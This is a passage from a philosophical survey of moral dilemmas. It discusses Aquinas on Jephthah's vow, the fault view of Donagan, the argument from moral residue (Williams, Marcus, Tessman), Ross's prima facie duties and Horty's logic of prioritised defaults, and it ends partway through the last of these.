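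The priest has no bad intention or culpable belief to give up, so if this were a dilemma, it would be the kind that Aquinas is supposed to reject. Aquinas tells him not to drink the poisoned wine on any account. He should keep it in a suitable vessel with the relics, put other wine into the chalice, resume the mass from the consecration of the wine, and complete the sacrifice. According to Mann's review, Dougherty explains that the apparent dilemma leaves out a crucial circumstance. The priest does wrong if he refuses to drink the consecrated wine in ordinary conditions, but not if the wine is poisoned. The solution is convincing because the other wine allows the priest to fulfil the rule's purpose. It would be less convincing if there were no other wine.

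Mann instead classed this case as a dilemma for an innocent agent. He suggested that Aquinas's instructions might only stop the situation from getting worse, without making the priest's conduct innocent. But Aquinas introduces his answer with the principle "Just as God does not command an impossibility, so neither does the Church", which suggests he thought the priest could satisfy the Church's rules completely.

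### Jephthah's vow

In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if God gives him victory over the Ammonites, he will sacrifice whoever first comes out of his house to meet him. He wins, and the first to come out is his daughter, his only child. He must now either murder her or break a vow to God.

Aquinas discusses the story in *Whether a vow should always be about a better good*. Some acts are good in themselves but can have evil results, and a vow to do one of them "must not be kept" if the result would be evil. Jephthah's vow was of this type, because the creature that met him might have been one he could not lawfully sacrifice, "such as an ass or a human being". Aquinas quotes a remark, which he attributes to Jerome, that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it.

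Jephthah's fault, then, was to make a vow without considering whom he might meet. But if the vow ceased to bind him when his daughter came out, he faced no dilemma. To spare her without doing wrong, he only had to recognise that the vow no longer applied, not undo his mistake in making it.

Mann argues that Aquinas's text does not fully fit this view. He reads the next article of the *Summa*, *Whether all vows are binding*, as requiring people to keep every vow they can, and Jephthah could keep his. Together, the two articles imply that Jephthah would do wrong whether he kept the vow or broke it. It is also hard to blame him for making the vow, since what he promised was not wrong in itself and the Bible says that "the Spirit of the Lord" had come upon him. Mann therefore concludes that Aquinas recognised at least one dilemma without prior fault.

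Aquinas answers part of this. He attributes Jephthah's faith and devotion to the Holy Ghost, but attributes the vow's lack of discretion to Jephthah himself. He also discusses King Herod, who swore to give a dancer whatever she asked for, and she asked for the head of John the Baptist. Mann accepts that Aquinas thought Herod could break this oath without doing wrong, but thinks a vow is different because it is a promise made directly to God, and breaking it is a form of disloyalty. Even a stronger obligation can still have limits, however, and Aquinas states one when he says that a vow with an evil result must not be kept. The general rule in the next article is naturally read as subject to this limit.

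The Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas's discussion mentions another limit. If a vow conflicts with a greater good, a competent authority must decide that the person is not to keep it. Vows therefore have exceptions, but this also gives Mann some support, since one could infer that the vow binds until the authority has decided.

Mann later changed his mind about much of this. In his review, he says Dougherty provides "powerful evidence" that Aquinas did think all dilemmas result from an earlier fault. He still believes that neither Aquinas nor Dougherty fully explains Jephthah's vow, and that one can read the passages on vows either way. The text about evil results seems to favour Dougherty, although it does so by removing the dilemma.

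### The modern version

The Finnish logician Georg Henrik von Wright brought Aquinas's distinction into modern deontic logic in 1968, and credited the philosopher Peter Geach with drawing his attention to it. Geach himself thought that God's providence ensures that innocent people never face dilemmas. Donagan did not rest his version on providence. As Mann's essay quotes him, he defined the distinction in terms of systems of moral rules:

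- A system allows conflicts *simpliciter* if someone who has so far obeyed all its rules could find that obeying one of them means breaking another.
- A system allows conflicts *secundum quid* if someone could find this as a result of having broken at least one of the rules.

Donagan thought that a sound system could allow the second kind of conflict but not the first. He also claimed that Aquinas thought any system with conflicts of the first kind was inconsistent. Mann objects that Aquinas uses the word "impossible" in this context only in two early works. In the *Summa*, he uses *inconveniens*, which usually means something closer to "unfitting".

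Under Donagan's definition, the earlier wrong must have caused the conflict. Having once stolen a pen does not put a woman at fault when an airline's changes leave her with two incompatible appointments. Mann notes that original sin would not provide the necessary fault either, because everyone shares it and it does not explain why this person faces this conflict.

The main argument for tolerating self-caused dilemmas is that a set of rules is not defective if it creates conflicts only for people who have already broken it. Mann illustrates this with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Suppose the player who moves second has a set of rules for avoiding defeat. Under the first rule, if the opponent starts in the centre, the player must reply in a corner. Under the second, whenever the opponent has two crosses in a line, the player must block it. The player ignores the first rule and replies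 on a side square. If the opponent plays well, the third cross creates two open lines at once, and the second rule requires the player to block both, which is impossible in one move. Nobody would blame the rules, because following them from the start would have kept the player safe.

The same reasoning applies to someone who makes two promises knowing that they conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donagan's position is that a moral theory is meant to guide people's behavior, and it is no surprise if things go wrong when they disregard it. An obvious reply, made by Thomas Hill, is that morality should still guide a guilty person from that moment on.

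The game also shows that Donagan needs to prove more than consistency in Marcus's sense. He needs to prove that people who have obeyed all the rules so far always have an option that breaks none of them. If this is true, people who keep choosing such options will never be trapped, whatever happens to them and whatever others do. In noughts and crosses, one can check the claim by going through every sequence of moves. Nobody can do this for morality, so defenders of the claim must rely on providence, as Geach does, or argue case by case that the rules leave innocent people a way out. The comparison with a game shows that the view is coherent, but gives no evidence that morality works this way.

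### Where fault begins

A knowing double promise should be the easiest case for the view. In Mann's example, Abel promises loans to Baker and Charlie at the same time, but can then make only one. Suppose he knew this when he promised. He was clearly at fault. He cannot get out of the conflict by giving up a belief or an intention, because he has already made the promises and both men are counting on the money, so he needs Baker or Charlie to release him.

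Aquinas's treatment of Herod suggests a way to remove some dilemmas of this type. If Abel had promised the money to Baker first, one could say that the promise to Charlie never bound him, because he could not keep it without wronging Baker. This is hard on Charlie, who did nothing wrong. It also doesn't resolve cases where Abel makes both promises at once, since neither promise came first.

Now suppose that Abel had enough money for both loans when he promised them, but his bank failed the next day. According to the fault view, he is no longer in a dilemma, and he may only be obligated to make one loan or the other. Yet Baker and Charlie have received the same promises as before, and Abel is short of the same amount. It is easier to see why his earlier knowledge should affect how much we blame him than why it should decide whether he can now avoid wrongdoing, which defenders of the view have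 to explain.

Many double bookings fall between these two cases. A person may forget an appointment or fail to check a diary. A reasonable test, taken from Aquinas's account of ignorance, is whether the person was negligent in not knowing something they ought to have known. Someone who never looks at a diary before making promises is negligent, but someone who checks carefully is not, even if an assistant has written down the wrong day.

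Cases where the agent could have foreseen the risk of a conflict are more difficult. Mann imagines a young man called Lloyd, who promises to weed his parents' farm on the next dry day. That day turns out to be the sabbath, when his parents have taught him not to work. He could have foreseen this risk, since one day in seven is a sabbath, but it seems harsh to call his promise wrong. His parents release him from it, and he is sorry to have let them down. Mann thinks this exchange makes sense only if Lloyd really was in a dilemma. An opponent can reply that it also makes sense if his obligation to keep the promise was defeated, because his parents were still expecting his help.

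If foreseeing a possible conflict were enough for fault, almost every promise would be a fault. The doctor who promises to attend a wedding knows that she might meet an injured cyclist on the way. Mann objects similarly to the idea that any act leading to a dilemma is wrong for that reason. That idea would make the fault view nearly impossible to refute, but only by blaming people for harmless acts. It would even condemn an act that did great good and left the agent with a trivial conflict, such as an obligation to mow two lawns at once.

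The fault must therefore be identifiable even if no conflict had followed. Driving while drunk meets this condition because it is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Jephthah's vow arguably meets it too, since it put at risk anyone who might come out of his house, and he could easily have promised something else. Criminal courts face a related question when defendants plead an emergency they created. A plausible standard would count taking a risk as a fault only if the agent lacked a good enough reason to take it, given how likely and how serious the conflict was. Lloyd and the doctor are not at fault by this standard, so defenders of the view must show that each had a permissible option.

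The fault view is hardest to defend when someone else sets the trap, because the agent may have taken no risk at all. The priest with the poisoned chalice can use other wine, and the person questioned about the fugitive can keep silent. Sophie has no such alternative, since the guard will have both children killed if she refuses to choose. By the glossators' reasoning about silence, the guard alone would be responsible for those deaths, and Sophie could refuse without doing wrong. Defenders of the fault view who find this unacceptable must say that she may hand over one child to save the other. If both answers are wrong, every option is forbidden and the fault view is false, because Sophie did nothing to bring the choice about.

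## The view that blameless agents can be forced to do wrong

Some philosophers accept that Sophie does wrong whichever option she takes, even though nothing she did led to the choice. The best known are Bernard Williams, Ruth Barcan Marcus, Bas van Fraassen, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and, more recently, Lisa Tessman. They must show that opponents leave something out when they rank the obligations or say that the agent need only fulfil one or the other. They must also give up at least one of the principles that turn a dilemma into a contradiction.

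### Different duties and equal claims

Sartre's student has obligations from two different sources. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Sartre describes him as torn between two kinds of morality. Devotion to his mother is narrow but certain to do some good, whereas the fight against the Germans is a much larger cause to which he might contribute nothing. Williams used the example of Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his expedition against Troy proceed. As a commander he ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill his child. McConnell adds Isabella, the devout sister in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, who can save her brother's life only by sleeping with the man who condemned him.

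Defenders of dilemmas can say that such duties have no common scale, so neither has to outweigh the other. But the student may simply not know which obligation is stronger.

Sophie's obligations both come from the same rule, that a mother ought to protect her children. The rule applies equally to her son and her daughter, and neither would take priority even if she knew more. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical. Marcus's own example, which Greenspan (1983) discusses, is a doctor with two patients who need him equally. Marcus holds that the doctor ought to save each, though he cannot save both. Greenspan takes her to mean that the doctor's problem is not just uncertainty about which patient to save.

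When the two obligations are symmetrical, the agent's ignorance can't explain the conflict, but it is natural to give the disjunctive answer, that the agent only has to save one or the other. Many people would accept this about the doctor. It is less convincing about the student, because "do either" sounds like a refusal to take his question seriously. It is also hard to accept about Sophie, who in the novel gives up her daughter and saves her son, because it is not obvious that saving him met her obligation to her daughter.

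One could also say, as the glossators might have, that the guard alone is responsible. In *Moral Failure*, a reply to critics of her book of that name, Tessman (2016) uses a relevant argument by Anja Karnein. Two children are drowning near two swimmers, and one swimmer walks away. He has treated the other swimmer unfairly, but the children have not, so she must now try to rescue both. Similarly, the guard's crime does not reduce what Sophie owes her children. Sayre-McCord, though an opponent of dilemmas, finds it plausible that the guard was so diabolical partly because he put her in one. An opponent can still reply that all she ever owed each child was to do what she could.

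### Which principle to give up

Williams gave up agglomeration. In a passage quoted by Beirlaen, he says that someone aware of a conflict does not think "that he ought to do both of the things", but only that he ought to do each. This matches the person's ability to do each but not both. On its own, this argument relies on the disputed cases. Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical consistency* gives a more independent reason, based on comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. People who discover that two of their beliefs cannot both be true, and decide that one is false, no longer hold it. But people who act on one of two incompatible desires may still have the other, and regret what they missed. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire in this respect. If he is right, there is less reason to expect obligations to fit together as truths must, although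 they might persist like desires and still obey agglomeration.

Williams also held that obligations conflict because of how the world is, not because of logic. Agamemnon seems obliged both to kill his daughter and not to kill her. Williams redescribed these as an obligation to further the expedition and an obligation not to kill her, which Agamemnon could fulfil together if the goddess were not delaying the fleet. This makes the situation look less contradictory, but if furthering the expedition necessarily involves killing her, then by inheritance he ought to kill her after all. Williams therefore still needs an answer to the argument from deontic consistency.

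In her 1980 essay *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, Marcus pointed out that people who can do each of two things cannot always do both. Anyone who wants to keep "ought implies can" should therefore expect "ought" to work the same way, and reject agglomeration. Van Fraassen rejected it because he took "you ought to do this" to mean that some command or value in force calls for it. Different sources can issue different commands without any of them commanding both acts. This account fits Agamemnon, who faces separate demands from the army and his family, better than it fits Sophie.

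Beirlaen proposes restricting agglomeration so that two obligations combine only if the agent can fulfil both. If Mary has promised to be at the gym at seven and at the airport at ten, she ought to do both. If she has promised to be at both places at seven, each obligation stands, but they do not combine into an obligation to do both. This restriction preserves more everyday reasoning than Williams's solution and comes from "ought implies can", which most opponents of dilemmas accept.

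Sinnott-Armstrong instead rejected "ought implies can" as a strict rule. One of his arguments concerns people who make themselves unable to meet their obligations. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend at six, then goes to a cinema so far away that by five he can no longer arrive in time. If "ought implies can" is true, his obligation ends at five, and he has escaped it by going to the cinema. Sinnott-Armstrong thought the principle seems true because there is usually no point in telling people to do what they cannot do.

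The example involves only one obligation, so it does not presuppose dilemmas. An opponent can reply that the obligation ended at five and that the man is to blame for making himself unable to keep his promise. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends the principle by linking obligations to reasons for action, reasons to acts the agent could perform, and those acts to ability and opportunity. Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about the man in the cinema, that man is at fault for being unable to keep his promise, so a further argument is needed to show that an obligation survives when the agent is blameless.

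Tessman also rejects "ought implies can", and her examples do not depend on fault. She argues that a person's needs can create a moral requirement even if nobody can meet them, as when someone needs a replacement for something irreplaceable. A parent whose child has an incurable disease may think both "I must" and "I can't". In her reply to critics, Tessman says she rejects "ought implies can" rather than agglomeration because her intuitive judgments favour doing so. Rejecting agglomeration would not help in the parent's case anyway, since there is only one requirement and nothing to combine it with.

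The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Tessman's *Moral Failure* suggests another explanation of the parent's sense of failure. The parent may not be sure that a cure was impossible, and may wonder whether one more late night of research would have turned up a clinical trial. In that case, the feeling is compatible with "ought implies can".

### The argument from moral residue

The most influential argument for circumstantial dilemmas begins with how people feel after a conflict. Williams and Marcus are its best-known proponents, although Williams wrote of regret where later versions speak of remorse or guilt. The following version adapts the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

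1. After acting, the agent feels remorse or guilt.
2. This feeling is appropriate.
3. If the agent had taken any other available option, they would have felt remorse or guilt that was equally appropriate.
4. Remorse or guilt is appropriate only if the agent has done something wrong.

Conclusion: the agent would have done something wrong whichever option they took.

Sophie seems to fit the argument well. She feels terrible guilt about her daughter, and would have felt it about her son if she had given him up instead. If she felt none, we would think something was morally wrong with her. The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent must reject at least one of them. The first premise is a psychological claim that few would dispute in Sophie's case.

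One objection is to the second and third premises. McConnell argues that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which people can feel without believing they have done wrong. They can regret a fire at a neighbour's house that they had nothing to do with, or something they did for good reasons. In an example from Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but will rightly not think she has done wrong.

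Regret can be as intense as remorse, so we cannot tell from the strength of Sophie's feeling which of the two it is. Remorse differs from regret partly because it involves believing that one has done wrong. Saying that remorse is appropriate for Sophie therefore assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Defenders can answer that regret is too weak a description. The medic hurts the soldier for his own good, and he may thank her, whereas Sophie's daughter gains nothing from being given up. Sophie's feeling about her daughter's death also differs from a sympathetic stranger's, because she made the choice. Williams later introduced the term "agent-regret" for what people feel about harm they themselves caused. But his main example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If agent-regret is appropriate for the driver, it can be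 appropriate for someone who has done nothing wrong, so it does not support the argument's conclusion either.

McConnell developed a similar case into an objection to the fourth premise. Bill is driving through a village on a snowy day, within the speed limit and with the right of way. Johnny, a seven-year-old on a sledge, skids out of a side street under Bill's car and dies instantly. Bill could not have seen Johnny coming, but Bill feels something best described as remorse or guilt. In one sense this feeling is unwarranted, and a friend might suggest therapy. Yet it would be disturbing if Bill simply said that the death was not his fault and that he owed the parents no apology.

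If Bill's guilt is appropriate, the fourth premise is false. If it is natural but not appropriate, Sophie's may be too, and the second and third premises need more support than the fact that anyone would feel as she does. Some psychologists divide moral thinking into fast emotional responses and slower reasoning. On their view, we should expect such feelings, because breaking what is normally a moral rule triggers the emotional response whether or not there was a good reason to break it.

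People may also owe something after a conflict without having done wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they promised. Simon Blackburn gives a case with no moral conflict, in which a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda will probably still encourage Belinda and offer her advice. An apology or some extra help can therefore express concern for the person who lost out, without being an admission of wrongdoing.

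Defenders can point out that Bill did not choose to hit Johnny, while Sophie knowingly gave up her daughter. This important difference might make Bill's guilt mistaken and Sophie's correct. But the medic also acts knowingly, so acting knowingly is not enough to make guilt correct. Defenders have to add that Sophie violated an obligation to her daughter, which again assumes the conclusion.

Tessman describes a further difficulty, raised by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (Blog of the APA, 2017). People who fail at an impossible task often believe they have failed morally, but nobody around them agrees. Arpaly asked why we should trust them rather than the onlookers. Tessman answered that we want other people to find certain ways of harming us unthinkable, as well as wrong. Onlookers are not in the situation that produces this response, so if we always adopted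 their point of view, we would lose a valuable way of responding to each other.

Williams's story of a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger illustrates Tessman's point. If the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many", because she might have hoped that he would save her without asking. In the same way, one might think less of Sophie's love for her daughter if she calmly concluded that she had fulfilled her duty. But this shows only that it is good to be the kind of person who feels guilty, not that the guilty person's belief is true. The Notre Dame reviewer similarly complains that Tessman describes the experience of an impossible requirement without giving enough reason to trust it.

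Tessman's reply depends on her view of what morality is. She is a constructivist, meaning she thinks people create moral requirements through their judgments and practices. On her version, a requirement has authority because people have confidence in it, so there is no separate moral fact that Sophie's judgment might fail to match. Tessman admits this is dangerous, since communities have also treated terrible values as beyond question. Those who think moral facts do not depend on our confidence have no reason to accept her reply.

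Cholbi uses his account of deliberation to explain self-reproach without assuming that dilemmas exist. On this account, an apparent dilemma frustrates the agent's hope of reaching a verdict. That could explain why someone like Sartre's student remains dissatisfied with himself whatever he does, but it seems to describe Sophie poorly, because her pain is about her daughter, not her failure to reach a verdict.

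The argument from moral residue therefore does not establish that there are dilemmas. But opponents still have to explain why an agent who has done everything morality required should care so much about the person whose claim lost.

### Losses that cannot be compensated

If residue always showed that someone had done wrong, there would be far too many dilemmas. A man who misses lunch with a friend to help an accident victim may feel bad about it and owe the friend an apology, but hardly anyone thinks he did wrong. Tessman avoids this result by distinguishing two kinds of moral requirement.

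- A negotiable requirement protects something that the agent can replace or compensate for. If a more important requirement overrides it, it no longer binds the agent.
- A non-negotiable requirement protects something that has no substitute, and violating it imposes "a cost that no one should have to bear". It still binds the agent even if another requirement overrides it.

The lunch is negotiable because the friends can meet another day. To decide which losses nobody should have to bear, Tessman uses Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities central to human dignity. A requirement is non-negotiable if violating it would push someone below an acceptable level of these capabilities.

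Like Ross, Tessman accepts that one obligation can override another in settling what to do, but she denies that this always cancels the overridden obligation. She therefore counts some conflicts as dilemmas even though one option is clearly best. These conflicts would not qualify if a genuine dilemma requires both obligations to be undefeated.

In one of Tessman's cases, a parent is hiding with a group of people when the parent's baby starts to cry. Unless the parent smothers the baby, the people hunting them will kill everyone, including the baby. Someone can think the parent should smother the baby and still hesitate to say the parent has done nothing wrong. Tessman describes this as a difference between guiding action and assessing it. In *Idealizing Morality* (2010), she says we can't tell whether an option is good enough from the fact that it is the best available.

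It is not always clear which requirements are non-negotiable. Tessman considers a health service that cannot afford both basic care for everyone and expensive treatment that would extend some patients' lives. If both are non-negotiable, the service fails whichever it funds. But she notices that once the money for the expensive treatment is gone, people are less inclined to think it was ever required. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay takes this as a sign that we are still strongly drawn to "ought implies can". It also suggests that people may adjust their view of what they owe to match what they can afford, the sort of adjustment Tessman warns against.

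Tessman does not think that unavoidable failure deserves blame. In her reply to critics, she writes that "Blame, including self-blame or guilt, is not exactly right" in these cases, and that she feels a pained recognition of having failed. She therefore does not need the second and third premises of the argument from residue, at least where they concern guilt. But this makes her position closer to her opponents' than it first appears, because her cases need not be dilemmas in Sayre-McCord's sense, which requires that blame or guilt be appropriate.

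Critics doubt that a requirement without blame is still a requirement. Eva Kittay, in *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?*, argues that ethics needs both "ought implies can" and the idea that moral theory must guide action. The Notre Dame reviewer says that Tessman's morality is extremely demanding, because it requires the impossible, but also not demanding at all, because nobody has to do the impossible, only to feel awful about not doing it. Tessman replies that guiding action is a moral theory's central task but not its only one. A theory that can also describe failure prevents people from feeling righteous about a terrible act just because the alternatives were worse.

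### Making conflicts rarer

Marcus thought that dilemmas had a practical lesson. In her 1980 essay, she proposed that people ought to conduct their lives and arrange their institutions so as to minimise conflicts of obligation. She called this a second-order principle because it is about other obligations. It tells people to act in such a way that, if they ought to do A and ought to do B, they can do both:

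O((OA ∧ OB) → ◇(A ∧ B))

Without the first O, this principle is the thesis McConnell uses to deny that there are dilemmas. Marcus thinks this thesis is often false but that people should try to make it true. She does not expect them to succeed completely, because nobody can foresee every conflict. She therefore treats the principle as an ideal to which "ought implies can" does not apply.

The principle makes sense even if nobody is at fault. Suppose a hospital has one doctor on duty at night, which is reasonable given how few emergencies it gets. One night two patients arrive at once and the doctor can save only one. Neither the doctor nor the hospital was negligent, but the hospital now has a reason to put a second doctor on call, because a patient had a claim to treatment that nobody could meet. The hospital would have the same reason if its planning had been careless.

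Marcus thought that people would have less motive to prevent conflicts if they believed that every conflict had a solution without residue. An opponent of dilemmas can reply that the patient's death is motive enough. This seems right, so Marcus's principle that we should prevent conflicts is not strong evidence that dilemmas exist. Someone who accepts the disjunctive answer can also follow the principle.

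The principle could also be taken too far. The surest way to avoid conflicting obligations is to have no friends, make no promises and take no responsibility for anyone, but that would be a bad life and help nobody. Not everyone who faces a conflict has broken the principle, since otherwise every conflict would be self-caused.

Institutions matter because some people face conflicts far more often than others. Tessman argues that oppression systematically produces dilemmas by removing people's good options. She describes a woman who stays with an abusive partner because she depends on him for money, and so fails to protect her child from abuse. Money and a safe place to live might give this woman a way to avoid doing wrong, which better advice would not. The partner is the wrongdoer, but people who had no part in the abuse can still have a reason to provide the money and housing.

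Two recent papers on health care illustrate the limits of prevention. In 1984, Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" for what health workers feel when institutions stop them from doing what they think is right. *Moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026) criticises definitions that depend on institutional obstacles or on personal failings such as a lack of courage. *The moral significance of moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026) argues that distress is a fitting response when someone is genuinely unable to meet a moral requirement. On this view, hospitals that treat distress only as a cause of burnout or a reason for reform overlook the possibility that the worker has understood the situation correctly.

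## The view that ranking obligations removes most conflicts

On a widely held middle view, obligations often conflict, but ranking them resolves nearly all of these conflicts. Few people face a choice like Sophie's. Most conflicts are more like the one between keeping a lunch appointment and helping an accident victim, where everyone can see which obligation matters more. Ross described how an agent weighs obligations, and logicians have since built formal systems that show how far a ranking can resolve conflicts.

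### Ross on weighing duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then has a chance to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He thinks he would be justified in breaking the promise. G. E. Moore, whose theory was Ross's main target, held that the right act is the one that produces the most good, so he would say that breaking the promise is right because helping does more good. Ross thought that he would have two duties, to keep his promise and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress would be "more of a duty" in these circumstances.

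Moore and Ross agree about the accident but not about closer cases. Suppose Ross can either keep a promise to one man, doing him 1,000 units of good, or break it and do 1,001 units of good for someone to whom he has promised nothing. Moore's principle requires Ross to break the promise. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify this. A utilitarian can reply that a broken promise also damages people's trust in promises, so the totals are never really this close. But however great that damage is, one can imagine a benefit just large enough to outweigh it too, so that breaking the promise again does only slightly more good. Ross also thought that if two men are dying alone together and one has made the other a promise, he still ought to keep it, although nobody else's trust is at stake.

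Ross defines a prima facie duty as a characteristic that an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. An act of that kind would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant a fact about the situation. He compared such duties to forces such as gravity. How a body moves depends on all the forces acting on it, and a force that does not prevail is still there. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise in order to help an accident victim still recognises a duty to keep it, and so feels "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction".

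The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties in Ross's theory: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to do as much good as possible, and not to harm others. Other duties derive from these. For example, people ought to obey the law partly out of gratitude for its benefits, partly because they implicitly promise to by living in a country, and partly because good laws benefit everyone.

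On this theory, conflict is normal. Ross thought that probably every act that benefits one person also harms another, so almost everything anyone does is prima facie right in some respects and prima facie wrong in others. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

### Why Ross rejected a fixed ranking

Ross did not rank the five duties in an order that would settle which one prevails, but he thought some are generally more stringent than others. We may not kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another, so the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them. Promises, debts and the repair of past wrongs also usually come before doing good in general.

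Ross's own examples rule out a fixed order. Relieving distress outweighs a promise in the case of the accident, but a promise outweighs doing good in the case of the 1,001 units. No single ranking of "keep promises" and "do good" gives both results, because the answer depends on how serious the promise is and how much good is at stake. Ross therefore says he can give no general rules for comparing the strength of duties, and quotes Aristotle's remark that "The decision rests with perception". The agent studies the situation until one duty seems more pressing than any other.

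Ross compared judging what to do in a particular case to judging a poem. A reader can say which qualities make the poem beautiful and which spoil it, but cannot calculate from them how beautiful it is as a whole. Ross thought that the general principles were as certain as the axioms of arithmetic, but that judgments about particular cases were only probable, so anyone who acts on them takes a moral risk.

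An obvious objection is that this leaves the agent without a principle where one is needed. Ross replied that Moore was no better off. Moore believed that knowledge and pleasure are both good, and a follower of his who must choose which to produce can only form an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair answer to Moore, but it does not help someone who hoped that a moral theory would settle hard cases. Ross lists what such a person should consider but does not say which duty will outweigh the others in a given case. He also describes the agent as finding one duty more pressing than any other, which is impossible if two are exactly equal.

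### Rules that can defeat one another

Rules that look inconsistent can become usable if one can override another. "Open the gate at noon" and "keep the gate shut all day" are inconsistent in Marcus's sense, but a porter given both instructions would probably manage by treating the first as an exception to the second. He would open the gate at noon and keep it shut the rest of the day, because the general instruction still binds him at every other hour.

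People reason about facts in the same way. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) use the example of a bird called Tweety. Birds fly, but penguins do not. If Tweety is a penguin, he is also a bird, so if neither rule had exceptions, he would both fly and not fly. People conclude that he does not fly, because the information that he is a penguin is a stronger reason than the information that he is a bird. In 1980, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for rules of this kind, called default rules, which hold unless something blocks them. Horty adapted it to obligations.

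Donagan also allowed for exceptions, but he wrote them into each rule as conditions. In many cases both methods lead to the same act, but letting rules defeat one another makes it easier to add a new one, because it is enough to say where it ranks. When exceptions are part of each rule, adding a rule may mean rewriting all the rules with which it could clash. For Donagan, a rule whose conditions are not met creates no obligation, whereas a defeated rule still applies to the agent, which is why Ross's promiser feels compunction and owes his friend something.

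### Horty's system

Horty's 2003 paper *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* gives a formal version of this idea. It starts with the facts of a situation, a list of rules and a ranking of those rules, and uses five steps to derive what the agent ought to do.

1. Each rule is a conditional ought. It has the form "if X is the case, the agent ought to do Y".
2. The facts trigger a conditional ought if they guarantee that X is the case. A rule about drowning children has no effect when no child is drowning.
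3. A priority ordering places some oughts above others. No ought ranks above itself, and if one ranks above a second and the second above a third, it ranks above the third too. Two oughts may also have no ranking between them.
4. One triggered ought defeats another if it ranks higher and the facts make it impossible to fulfil both.
5. A triggered ought is binding if no other ought defeats it.

Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on his way he passes a drowning child. There are two rules. If he has promised to have lunch with someone, he ought to do so, and if a child near him is drowning, he ought to rescue the child. The facts trigger both. The rescue ranks higher, and he cannot save the child and arrive on time, so the ought to rescue defeats the ought to have lunch. Only the rescue is binding. (The apology he then owes his friend is a contrary-to-duty obligation,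 because it applies only if he misses the lunch.)

A higher-ranked obligation defeats a lower one only when the two conflict, so changing the facts can change the result even if the ranking stays the same. He would be obligated to go to the lunch if there were no child, or if he could pull the child out and still arrive on time.

Ross's objection to fixed rankings therefore does not apply to the system. Someone has to provide the ranking, because the system does not calculate how important a promise is, and a person who follows Ross can provide a different ranking for each case after studying it.

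The fourth step needs care when more than two oughts are involved. Nair, in his summary of Horty's approach, calls a reason undefeated if no reason incompatible with it is better. Suppose a woman has promised to have lunch at a café near her home, and has made a more important promise to drive a colleague to the airport at the same time. But she has just taken medicine that makes it dangerous to drive, and her duty not to endanger people outranks both promises. On this definition, the airport promise defeats the lunch promise, although she will not be driving to the airport and could walk to the café. It seems better to say that only an undefeated ought can defeat another. This requires starting with the highest-ranked oughts and working down, which is difficult when following one rule triggers another.

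Comparing oughts in pairs can also give the wrong answer when several lesser considerations are on the same side. In an example from Nair and Horty, Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. His aunts Olive and Petunia will be there, and the trip would be worth making to see both of them but not to see only one. If the inconvenience ranks above seeing Olive and above seeing Petunia, it defeats each reason separately, which wrongly implies that Max should stay at home. Adding a reason to see both aunts and ranking it above the inconvenience fixes this, but does not explain how that reason's strength depends on the other two. Reasons also do not always add up. Two symptoms may each be a reason to give a patient the same drug, yet together indicate a different disease for which that drug is wrong. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how reasons combine.

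Some obligations also disappear without being outranked. If the friend cancels the lunch, the man no longer has to go, even if he has nothing more important to do. Philosophers call this undercutting, which happens when a new fact removes a reason instead of providing a stronger opposing one. The claim that Herod's oath never bound him to have John the Baptist killed is closer to undercutting than to ranking.

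### The dinner with the twins

Suppose a woman has accidentally promised to have a private dinner with each of two identical twins on the same evening. The promises are equally serious, and the twins would be equally disappointed. The facts trigger both oughts, but neither ranks higher, so neither defeats the other and both are binding.

In the case of the drowning child, the man ought to do whatever follows from fulfilling all the binding oughts. If he ought to rescue the child and can only do so by entering the water, he ought to enter the water. Applying the same method to the twins has absurd results. The premises are that she dines with the first twin, that she dines with the second, and that she cannot do both. These premises contradict each other, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so it would follow that she ought to sell her car, or do anything else. This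 is the deontic explosion that also threatened the opposed promises about Jones.

The remedy is to reason from maximal consistent subsets of the binding oughts instead of using all of them as premises at once. A subset is maximal consistent if the agent can fulfil every ought in it, but could not if any other binding ought were added. The woman has two such subsets, one containing only the dinner with the first twin and the other only the dinner with the second. It does not follow from either that she ought to sell her car.

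Nair suggests thinking of the oughts as goals and of each subset as a plan. When an agent's goals are incompatible, no single plan achieves them all. A maximal consistent subset is a set of goals that one plan can achieve, but that no plan could achieve if any of the agent's other goals were added.

It remains to say which subset counts, and Horty considers two answers. Write M for a maximal consistent subset and W for the facts:

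- On the conflict account, the agent ought to do Y if Y follows from W together with some M.
- On the disjunctive account, the agent ought to do Y if Y follows from W together with each M.

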